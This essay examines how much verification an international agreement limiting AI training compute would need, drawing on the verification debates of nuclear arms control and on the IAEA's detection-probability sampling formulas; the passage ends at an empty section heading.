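# How much verification an AI agreement needs: detection probability, deterrence and the standard of adequacy

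## What a verification standard has to decide

When states agree to limit a weapon or a technology, each needs a way to learn whether the others are keeping the agreement, which arms control specialists call verification. It has never been perfect, because satellites miss things, inspectors see only the places they visit, and governments that cheat try to hide the evidence. Any state that signs such an agreement therefore accepts some chance that a violation will go unnoticed. A verification standard sets out how large that chance may be, for which violations, and what happens when someone finds one. Governments argued over such standards for decades in nuclear arms control, and anyone who wants rival states to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now faces the same question.

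### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part because seismometers could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders suspected that they would also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) calls each number a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

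The documents of the time mostly support this, although the American number did begin as a calculation. In a letter of February 1963 (*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*), the chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained that the United States had asked for one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and an upper limit of 100 gave 20. In late 1962 Arthur Dean lowered the request to between eight and ten, citing progress in Vela, the American research programme on detecting tests. The later cut to seven also had a technical reason. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that experts had lowered their estimate of the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban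 Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963).

Seismology changed the number, but the ratio of one in five was a choice. Seismology also had no bearing on Dean's argument that a quota of two or three would in practice mean one, since the United States could never risk having none left. American officials with the same evidence also disagreed about what it meant. At a White House meeting on 18 February, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections made detection likely enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the head of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union could spread a careful series of tests over several locations, escape detection and learn something useful. Any treaty would also need two-thirds of the votes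 in the Senate, as Kennedy (1963) reminded reporters that March in *The President's News Conference*.

The Soviet number had even less to do with instruments. Moscow had already proposed three inspections in August 1960, against an American figure of 20, and had then withdrawn the idea altogether, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. When Dean offered his ratio, the Soviet deputy foreign minister rejected any scientific link between tremors and inspections. In January 1963 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he had offered a quota "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences", according to a note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev may also have had little room to negotiate. In *Looking Back*, a history of the treaty, Wittner writes that Khrushchev believed Washington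 would accept two to four inspections, persuaded the other Soviet leaders to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, tried to break the deadlock by looking at where Soviet earthquakes occurred. About 38 per cent were in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, remote regions where a spy would find little to see. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner argued that three inspections anywhere plus two for the Kuriles alone would deter secret testing about as well as five anywhere. The proposal failed, and in July, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground testing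 legal. According to a 1973 passage in the Congressional Record, the American position on inspection had not changed in the ten years since, despite enormous advances in seismology.

### From information to a finding

Checking on a treaty partner has three parts, though people often call the whole process "verification". Monitoring is collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Political leaders then make an official finding of compliance or violation, which may depend on more than the evidence.

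A case in Podvig and Woolf (2019), *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, shows the difference between monitoring, verification and deciding how to respond to a violation. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required each side to place its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s, US monitoring found one being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Verification meant comparing the site with the treaty text, which left little doubt that the radar was a violation. The United States then had to decide how to respond. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military significance, but the Reagan administration pursued the case forcefully, at a time when the accusation also helped it defend its own missile defence programme. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

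The evidence can come from several sources. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, which work without the other side's cooperation. In declarations, the parties tell each other what they have and where, and other evidence can then confirm or contradict these claims. On-site inspectors check in person. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds hardware monitoring, which relies on security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, or meters that record their power use. It also proposes whistleblower programmes, since a large AI project tends to employ hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. In this literature, the party that checks is the verifier and the party being checked is the prover. In an agreement between rivals, each state is usually both.

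### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley's essay gives a concrete AI example, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips. No run above that threshold may go ahead unless the other side knows of it and can monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

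The agreement sets no caps, so both countries go on building more powerful systems, but each gets warning. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a lead in AI might be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to join. He also concedes that a real arrangement would need to include other states that host chips and data centres.

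The threshold is measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations). Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

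The main reason to count operations, even though governments worry about what the finished model can do, is that chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI also needs data and algorithms, but only the chips are physical objects. Inspectors can count them, very few companies can make them, and they differ clearly from the chips in ordinary devices. A big training run also draws a lot of power and needs coordination, so it can leave traces before the model is complete. But compute is a proxy for capability, and Daley expects it to become a less reliable one. Better algorithms get more from the same number of operations, and reasoning models gain ability from computation at the time of use, without a new training run.

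### Where things stood in late 2026

Daley's agreement is hypothetical. In early December 2026, binding international limits on AI development with verification were still proposals. In April, Harack (2026, *AI Verification*) described a US-China oversight treaty only as something the two countries might one day sign.

On 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in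 the sand", commits Britain to using its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could develop into a verification system, but the compact does not exist yet.

The verification tools are further along than the diplomacy, but they are not yet ready to withstand a state determined to defeat them. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, and that five years of serious effort could change this. Amodo is running a pilot on a single rack of chips. Confidential computing, which is already available commercially, helps by letting one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on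 it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

### Five quantities

If the two governments still wanted Daley's agreement, their negotiators would have to settle five things before anyone could say whether the monitoring was good enough.

A verification standard first has to set the size of violation that the system must catch. When Kennedy asked in February 1963 how big a test could be run undetected, the answers in McCone's notes ranged from 10 to 30 kilotons. Rusk told senators that undetected testing was tolerable only if it was not extensive enough to affect the military balance substantially. A standard for AI has to specify how far over the threshold a hidden run may go before missing it counts as a failure, and whether ten smaller runs in ten data centres count as one.

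Detection probability is the chance that the verifier notices a violation of a given size within a stated time, so it means little until the size is specified. Using the 1963 figures, suppose that one of 60 suspicious tremors a year is a bomb, that inspectors choose which tremors to inspect at random, and that they always recognise a test site. Seven inspections would then find the bomb 12 per cent of the time, and three would find it 5 per cent of the time. If six of the 60 are bombs, the chance of finding at least one rises to 54 per cent with seven inspections and 28 per cent with three. Real inspectors would choose better than at random and would have other intelligence to go on, but the American position rested on roughly this reasoning. McCone, who disagreed with it, summarised the position as being that the system would catch a series of tests, and that anything less than a series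 would not be worth the risk to the cheat.

The standard also has to decide how quickly a violation must be detected. If the verifier finds a secret 90-day training run on day 60, the other government can still demand that it stop. By day 100 the model exists and somebody may have copied it. Daley thinks detection at that point provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning, so he wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

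Lowering the false alarm rate, the chance that the verifier flags compliant behaviour as a violation, also makes real violations harder to detect. Baker and colleagues describe a check called compute accounting, in which the verifier measures how many hours the chips in a data centre were active and checks whether the declared work explains them. The result depends on utilisation, or how efficiently the chips ran, which can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. If the verifier assumes 60 per cent and an honest laboratory achieves only 40, a third of the laboratory's chip-hours will look unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent instead, a laboratory that achieves 60 can finish its declared work in two-thirds of the expected time and use the rest for a hidden run.

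Finally, a standard has to decide how states will respond to a violation. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. A state can also prepare its own response. Rusk told the senators that the United States would stay ready to resume testing, which would limit the harm if the Soviet Union walked out and give it less reason to do so. If a government can recover quickly from a violation, it doesn't need to detect it as early.

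Engineers can supply some of these numbers. They can measure how often a sensor misses a run or flags an innocent one, but they can't determine how many misses a government should accept. American politicians have fought over that question under the labels "adequate" and "effective". Harack and colleagues ask how certain the verifier must be that the prover is complying, but decline to give a figure. They note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles came fairly close, after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of weapon. For AI, they expect that states could adjust many of the hardware checks to reach the certainty they want, though this would take time and money and create security risks.

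An example from Harack and colleagues shows that a coverage percentage alone can't determine whether verification is adequate. They consider a foolproof system that covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware. If that country has a million advanced chips, 200,000 are left uncovered, twenty times as many as in the cluster used for the 90-day run described above. Harack and colleagues say that leaving a fifth uncovered might be reasonable or unreasonable, depending on the political reasons for the agreement, and they leave that decision to the governments that negotiate it.

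## The American dispute over adequate and effective verification

American governments have had to answer the question that Harack and colleagues leave open when presenting treaties to the Senate. In the 1970s, officials under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter told senators that their treaties with the Soviet Union were "adequately" verifiable. Ronald Reagan's officials thought this too lax and promised that theirs would be "effectively" verifiable. People were still arguing about the difference in 2010, although the official definitions are hard to tell apart.

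### Adequate verification under Nixon, Ford and Carter

The older word, "adequate", comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons and missile defences. The talks produced two agreements in 1972 and the SALT II treaty in 1979, which the United States never ratified. None of them let either country send inspectors into the other. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that each side relied on its own satellites and other national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

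Satellites would inevitably miss some things, so officials had to define which violations they needed to detect. The physicist Allan Krass quotes their definition in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance", and would do so "in time for the United States to respond effectively". This definition covers the size of the violation, the timing of detection and the response, but not the probability of detection, which officials expressed in words. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided the term "verifiability" because it implied certainty, and instead rated their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low.

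Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave the main argument for this standard in the SALT II hearings, where he said that Soviet leaders faced a "double bind". Cheating small enough to escape notice would make no military difference and would not justify the political risk, while the United States would detect militarily significant cheating in time to react. Krass points out that this argument works only because both arsenals were already enormous. When each side has thousands of warheads, shifting the balance takes an effort so large that it is hard to hide.

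Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University tried to show how hard it would be to hide a new weapons programme. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing, they divided a new weapon's life into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States could observe every stage except research. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme at each of the other four stages, the programme would escape detection only 6 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The calculation treats the four chances as independent, which favours their argument, since a government that can hide a test may also know how to hide a factory. But Milburn and Watman thought the real odds of detection were much better than even, and that a major weapon took at least ten years to develop and deploy. They considered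 verification adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They saw no point in collecting evidence of minor breaches to win legal arguments.

A secret AI training run could be over in months, so anyone applying Brown's argument to an AI agreement would first have to show that a run large enough to matter is also hard to hide for that long.

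Even in nuclear arms control, adequacy was difficult to defend in public. Krass describes a proposal for a ban on producing bomb material, which its author considered adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A cheat could therefore make 1 per cent of the stockpile every year, or about a tonne of plutonium, with little fear of detection. That amount was trivial compared with existing stocks, but it was enough for at least 1,000 bombs a year, and Brown remarked that a president who called such a system adequate would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*. In the SALT II hearings, a senator told Brown that the word bothered him. He asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he was "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative.

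### Why Reagan's officials changed the standard

Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union had shown it was willing to break treaty provisions even when this created no military risk for the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted to be able to detect these violations too, because the United States would pay a political price if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that verification should give timely warning of real threats and also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". He also wanted negotiators to decide first which limits were worth having and then work out how to verify them, instead of choosing limits that satellites could check.

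Conservatives outside the government had been making a similar case for years. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that a series of "incremental violations" could alter the military balance even if no single one did. Dewey's *The Verification Issue* (1987), another Heritage paper, rejected all the assumptions behind the SALT standard. It argued that the possibility of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union, that the gains from cheating had often mattered militarily, and that the joint commission meant to settle complaints had achieved very little. Above all, Moscow had faced almost no penalty, and a government that is caught without consequences learns that it can cheat again.

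Others compared a treaty to a contract and argued that every breach mattered, whatever its military significance, because it showed whether the other party kept its word. Krass quotes one writer who thought the United States should not tolerate small lapses "lest we lose our credibility in insisting on adherence in large". Reagan acted on similar reasoning in May 1986, when he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he gave the continuing pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason and refused to accept a "double standard of compliance".

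Krass had two objections to the contract view. First, American contract law presumes that a party is innocent until proven otherwise, whereas the officials who insisted on the letter of the treaty usually presumed that the Soviet Union would cheat. Second, monitors who have to catch every small breach will raise more false alarms. He was more critical of people who treated a lack of evidence as suspicious in itself. They often said, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which is true by definition and, as an argument, would rule out any treaty.

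### Nitze and Baker define "effective"

Reagan's officials had to apply their own standard in 1987, when they signed the INF Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, told senators that "effective" verification meant that if the Soviet Union exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would notice early enough to react and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister quotes the testimony in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

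Nitze's definition was almost the same as the SALT one. It said more about the response, which had to deny the violator any benefit from cheating. But it still covered only militarily significant violations, and it dropped the small breaches that had so annoyed Reagan's officials.

In a speech of December 1987, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze acknowledged that nobody could rule out the Soviets hiding a missile somewhere on their territory. Only a right to inspect any place at any time would offer hope of ruling it out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without giving themselves away. Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, reported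 that Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the following month that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability", an argument Harold Brown could also have made about SALT II.

Other officials were just as cautious. Secretary of State George Shultz told the committee that "No treaty in and of itself can fully guarantee compliance with its terms" and promised to take any suspicious activity straight to the treaty's verification commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned to the older term and called the treaty "adequately verifiable", according to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*.

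Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, cited a classified estimate by the Pentagon's intelligence agency that the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they admitted to. Nitze replied that intelligence agencies' estimates varied and that the Soviet figures were broadly consistent with them.

The issue of small violations returned in 1992, during the hearings on START, the 1991 treaty that limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads. Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations", even if these posed no immediate danger to American security. This was the first real difference from the SALT standard. Baker's wording left open how many marginal violations make a pattern and how confident the monitors had to be of finding one.

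START also showed how loosely the word "effective" could be interpreted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) reported that American agencies lacked high confidence in their monitoring of several things, including mobile missiles in storage and the number of warheads that some missiles carried. The director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for stored missiles, and would say only that the Soviets had probably not hidden several hundred or more. The administration nevertheless called the treaty effectively verifiable, largely because it thought that Russia was now too weak to cheat and had little reason to. The committee mostly agreed, but said that the same gaps would have worried it far more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive.

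The Joint Chiefs told the senators that the cheating scenarios had minimal military significance, but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee complained that they should have specified a number, preferably before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. If the military never specifies one, no treaty can fail the adequacy standard. The episode supports critics' long-held suspicion that officials decide what counts as insignificant only once they know what they might miss.

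### The radar, the missile and the 1993 report

Both camps claimed that the record of Soviet behaviour supported their position. The clearest violation was the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to Dewey, it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence had not thought to look there. Dewey considers the violation militarily serious because a radar facing inward over Soviet territory could help direct interceptors at incoming missiles. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agrees that it was a violation but doubts that the radar could have helped shoot down American missiles.

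On the whole, the case supports the defenders of adequacy. The United States missed a building of that size for eighteen months, which is a long time, but still found it during construction. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, credits years of diplomatic pressure with getting the Soviets to dismantle it. The violation was still unresolved in 1987, when Dewey complained that Moscow faced almost no consequences for violations.

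The SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, is a better case for the critics. Hafemeister lists it as another clear-cut violation because it was a second new type of missile, which SALT II did not allow. The United States knew about it, although Dewey noted that analysts were still unsure whether it carried one warhead or more. But the Soviet Union kept the missile, and START later limited mobile missiles to 1,100 warheads without banning them. According to Thielmann, Russia went on producing the SS-25 under START. Reagan had responded by ceasing to observe SALT II, which the United States had never ratified and which would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. If the aim is to deny a violator the benefit of cheating, the response to the SS-25 failed. Brown's supporters could reply that the benefit was small because one more type of missile did not shift the balance.

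With the INF Treaty, the United States failed outright to detect a transfer of Soviet missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The American government had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviets had quietly transferred 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the rules on eliminating the missiles' re-entry vehicles. However, according to a Senate report quoted by Hafemeister, American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles.

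Whether 72 missiles are militarily significant depends on what they are compared with. They are equivalent to 4 per cent of all the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty, but 30 per cent of the SS-23s. Neither Brown's definition nor Nitze's includes a rule for choosing which percentage to use.

A strict approach also produced mistakes. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, after his agencies had split three to three on the evidence. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and a better understanding of its geology undermined it.

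When the Senate approved START in 1992, it sought an overall verdict by requiring the president to list Soviet violations of the main nuclear treaties, list what the Soviets had done to comply, and compare the military significance of the two. Hafemeister, who had helped to design the requirement, was scathing about the resulting report, which appeared in March 1993. It had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. For the INF Treaty, the comparison was a single sentence stating that on balance the treaty had strengthened Western security.

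Hafemeister weighed the violations against the missiles destroyed, as he thought the government should have done. He counted six violations, all of which he considered militarily insignificant, and a seventh probable one, the SS-23 transfers. Two of the six, for example, were the discovery of two SS-12 missiles at a base they should already have left and the Soviets' refusal, for ten days in 1990, to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads that the United States gave up.

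By this measure the treaty was clearly worth having. That answers Helms, who expected massive cheating, but it doesn't fully answer the people who regarded a treaty as a contract. They feared that a rival who got away with small violations would attempt larger ones. The number of missiles destroyed can't show whether they were right, and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could find out.

### Krass's explanation

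Krass thought that much of this argument was about military doctrine and whether arms control was a good idea at all. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of SIPRI's 1985 book, he called disputes over verification "surrogates" for those disagreements. Some strategists believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack. They could tolerate a few hundred undetected Soviet warheads, because a country that could always retaliate had little to fear from the extra weapons. Others believed that even a small lead gave a country political leverage, so they wanted monitors to catch small violations. Krass noted that three administrations had reported excellent Soviet compliance with SALT, and that Reagan's had rejected the agreements on the same evidence. He concluded that people should argue about doctrine openly, and that only a standard based on military significance could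 survive in practice.

A change in the evidence would count against him, and the evidence did change to some extent. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25 gave Reagan's officials grounds for complaint that Carter's did not have. However, Rostow set out the stricter standard before American satellites found the radar in 1983, so the radar cannot explain the original change in the standard.

Nitze's case also seems to count against Krass's theory, because his doctrine and his verification standard didn't match. In 1976, Thielmann recalls, Nitze was warning of an "impending strategic imbalance" in the Soviet Union's favour, so he clearly thought that relative numbers mattered. On Krass's theory, he should have worried about marginal violations. Yet eleven years later he was defending the INF Treaty with a definition under which they didn't matter. He may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation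 is that by 1987 he had a treaty to get through the Senate. The Congressional Research Service similarly observes that the two standards looked most alike when officials were testifying for ratification. Doctrine may explain people's initial positions, but whether they want the particular treaty seems to matter at least as much.

### New START with fewer measures

START expired in December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, in April 2010. The new treaty lowered the limit from 6,000 warheads to 1,550 and reduced verification. American monitors no longer watched the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk. START had required both sides to share data from nearly all their missile flight tests, while New START required this for at most five launches a year.

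Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, which supports such treaties, argued that New START needed fewer verification measures than START because it had fewer limits to check. START had restricted the weight that missiles could lift and the introduction of new types, so inspectors needed flight-test data. New START had neither restriction. Satellites had also improved, and American inspectors had spent 15 years getting to know the Russian forces. He accepted that verification often produces useful intelligence, but thought a measure belonged in a treaty only if it helped to check a limit.

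The critics included Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) distinguished the chance of detecting a violation from the effectiveness of verification, which also depends on the other side's record, the danger if it cheats and how hard it would be to respond. She thought New START did badly on both counts. She also argued that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. For example, 200 hidden warheads would be about 3 per cent of the START limit but 13 per cent of the New START limit.

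Senator Christopher Bond, the vice-chairman of the Intelligence Committee, concentrated on counting warheads. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the United States could do most of the counting by satellite. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot detect. In *New START Treaty*, Bond (2010) objected that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. Even if inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, this would prove that one declaration was false, not that Russia had exceeded the overall limit.

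Bond's percentages give a rough detection probability. Suppose that Russia has 400 missiles and secretly puts five extra warheads on each of 40 of them, adding 200 warheads. Ten random inspections a year would have about a 66 per cent chance of checking at least one of these missiles within a year, and about a 96 per cent chance within three years. If Russia did this to only four missiles, adding 20 warheads, the chance within a year would be about 10 per cent. These figures assume that Russia can't remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive. On these numbers, the inspections would satisfy Brown, since they would probably catch large-scale cheating before long, but they would be much less useful for finding Baker's marginal violations.

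The Obama administration's main defence was that Russian cheating would not matter much. The Washington Times (2010) reported that a classified State Department report had called the benefits to Russia "questionable". Bond quoted another State Department passage saying that American submarines and bombers could retaliate even after "large-scale cheating". He asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of cheating was militarily significant. The two sides divided much as Krass would have predicted. The State Department counted the warheads that would survive an attack, while Bond worried about the political shock of a Russian breakout.

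As Bond's question implies, the safer a country would be without a treaty, the easier it is to call the treaty adequately verifiable, and the less the country needs it. Thielmann offers a partial answer in his paper, where he says he thinks regular information about the other side's forces also discourages both militaries from planning for the worst.

By 2010 both camps were using the word "effective". Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator, told senators that the question was whether the United States could detect significant cheating "well before such an attempt became a threat". This was the SALT standard under a newer name. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, eleven years after objections about verification helped defeat the nuclear test ban treaty.

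Krass had dismissed the change from "adequate" to "effective" as largely "semantic and symbolic". That is slightly unfair, because Rostow and Baker did want to catch violations that the older definition ignored. The stricter meaning also had consequences, mainly for treaties that earlier administrations had negotiated. According to Dewey, the Reagan administration decided that the verification provisions of SALT II and of the 1974 treaty on nuclear test sizes were not effective. For the INF Treaty, which it had negotiated itself, it settled for Nitze's definition, although it also obtained the right to send inspectors into the Soviet Union, which SALT had never included.

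## How the IAEA put numbers on detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, put its standard into numbers, whereas American officials never attached a probability to "adequate" or "effective". IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges those countries to accept these checks, which are called safeguards.

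The IAEA's model agreement with these countries gives the purpose of safeguards as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It defines none of these terms. The agency left that to an advisory group of technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) describes the group's work. After several years, the group decided that it needed figures for the size of a diversion, the time allowed for detecting it, the detection probability and the false alarm rate. An AI agreement would need the same four figures. In 1977 the experts presented theirs as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, deliberately not as requirements, and the agency accepted them as guidelines.

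### The figures

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the isotope uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below that level, the figure is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb. These figures allow for some loss in manufacturing. The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, lists them as the values "currently in use".

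The timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. They roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the rest of the bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
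| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

It is less clear how far the timeliness goals still apply. The three in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which allowed longer periods for countries where the agency had concluded there was no hidden nuclear material. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times and still ties inspection frequency to "timeliness detection goals", but its section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the one-month, three-month and one-year figures. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere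 Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the detection goals have not changed, but the agency no longer applies them everywhere.

The 2001 glossary gives two planning levels for detection probability, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 per cent. An inspection planned at the low level has a four in five chance of missing a diversion. The false alarm rate was usually 5 per cent or less in 2001, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example.

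### How many containers to check

These probabilities determine how much work inspectors have to do. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, and the state declares that each contains 1.6 kg of plutonium. The state would have to empty five of them to obtain 8 kg. The inspectors choose some containers at random and measure their contents. If they find even one empty container, they have detected the diversion.

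Call the number of containers N, the number of falsified ones d, and the number that inspectors check n. The chance that the inspectors leave out any particular falsified container is 1 − n/N. If these chances were independent, the inspectors would miss all d of them with probability (1 − n/N)^d. The agency sets this equal to β, the chance of a miss that it is willing to accept, and solves for n:

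(1 − n/N)^d = β

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

It then rounds n up to a whole number. For 90 per cent detection β is 0.1, and 0.1^(1/5) is about 0.63, so the inspectors need to check 37 of the 100 containers. They need to check 13 for 50 per cent detection and 5 for 20 per cent.

The chances aren't quite independent, because leaving one falsified container out of the sample makes the inspectors slightly more likely to pick another. The formula can therefore give a slightly larger sample than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact sample size is never larger than the one from the agency's formula, and is at most three items smaller. In this example the two methods give the same answers.

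The number of containers inspectors must check rises quickly with the detection probability they want. A 20 per cent chance of finding an empty container takes five measurements, a 50 per cent chance takes 13, a 90 per cent chance takes 37 and a 99 per cent chance takes 61. To be certain of finding one, they would have to check 96. The number depends just as much on the amount they want to catch. If only one container were empty, they would have to check 90 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

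The formula also assumes that an inspector who measures a falsified container always recognises it. If inspectors recognise only 80 per cent of the falsified containers they measure, checking 37 containers gives about an 83 per cent chance of detection instead of 90. The state could exploit this by taking a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 containers, which also yields 8 kg. Inspectors would then need to pick only five containers for a 90 per cent chance of including one that had been tampered with, but they would need an instrument precise enough to detect the missing tenth. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick measurements that reveal an empty container and slower ones that reveal small losses.

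*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) points out another simplification, which is to assume that all the containers hold the same amount. In a real store the amounts vary, so the state could empty the fullest containers and have fewer falsified ones to hide.

### Whether 8 kilograms is too much

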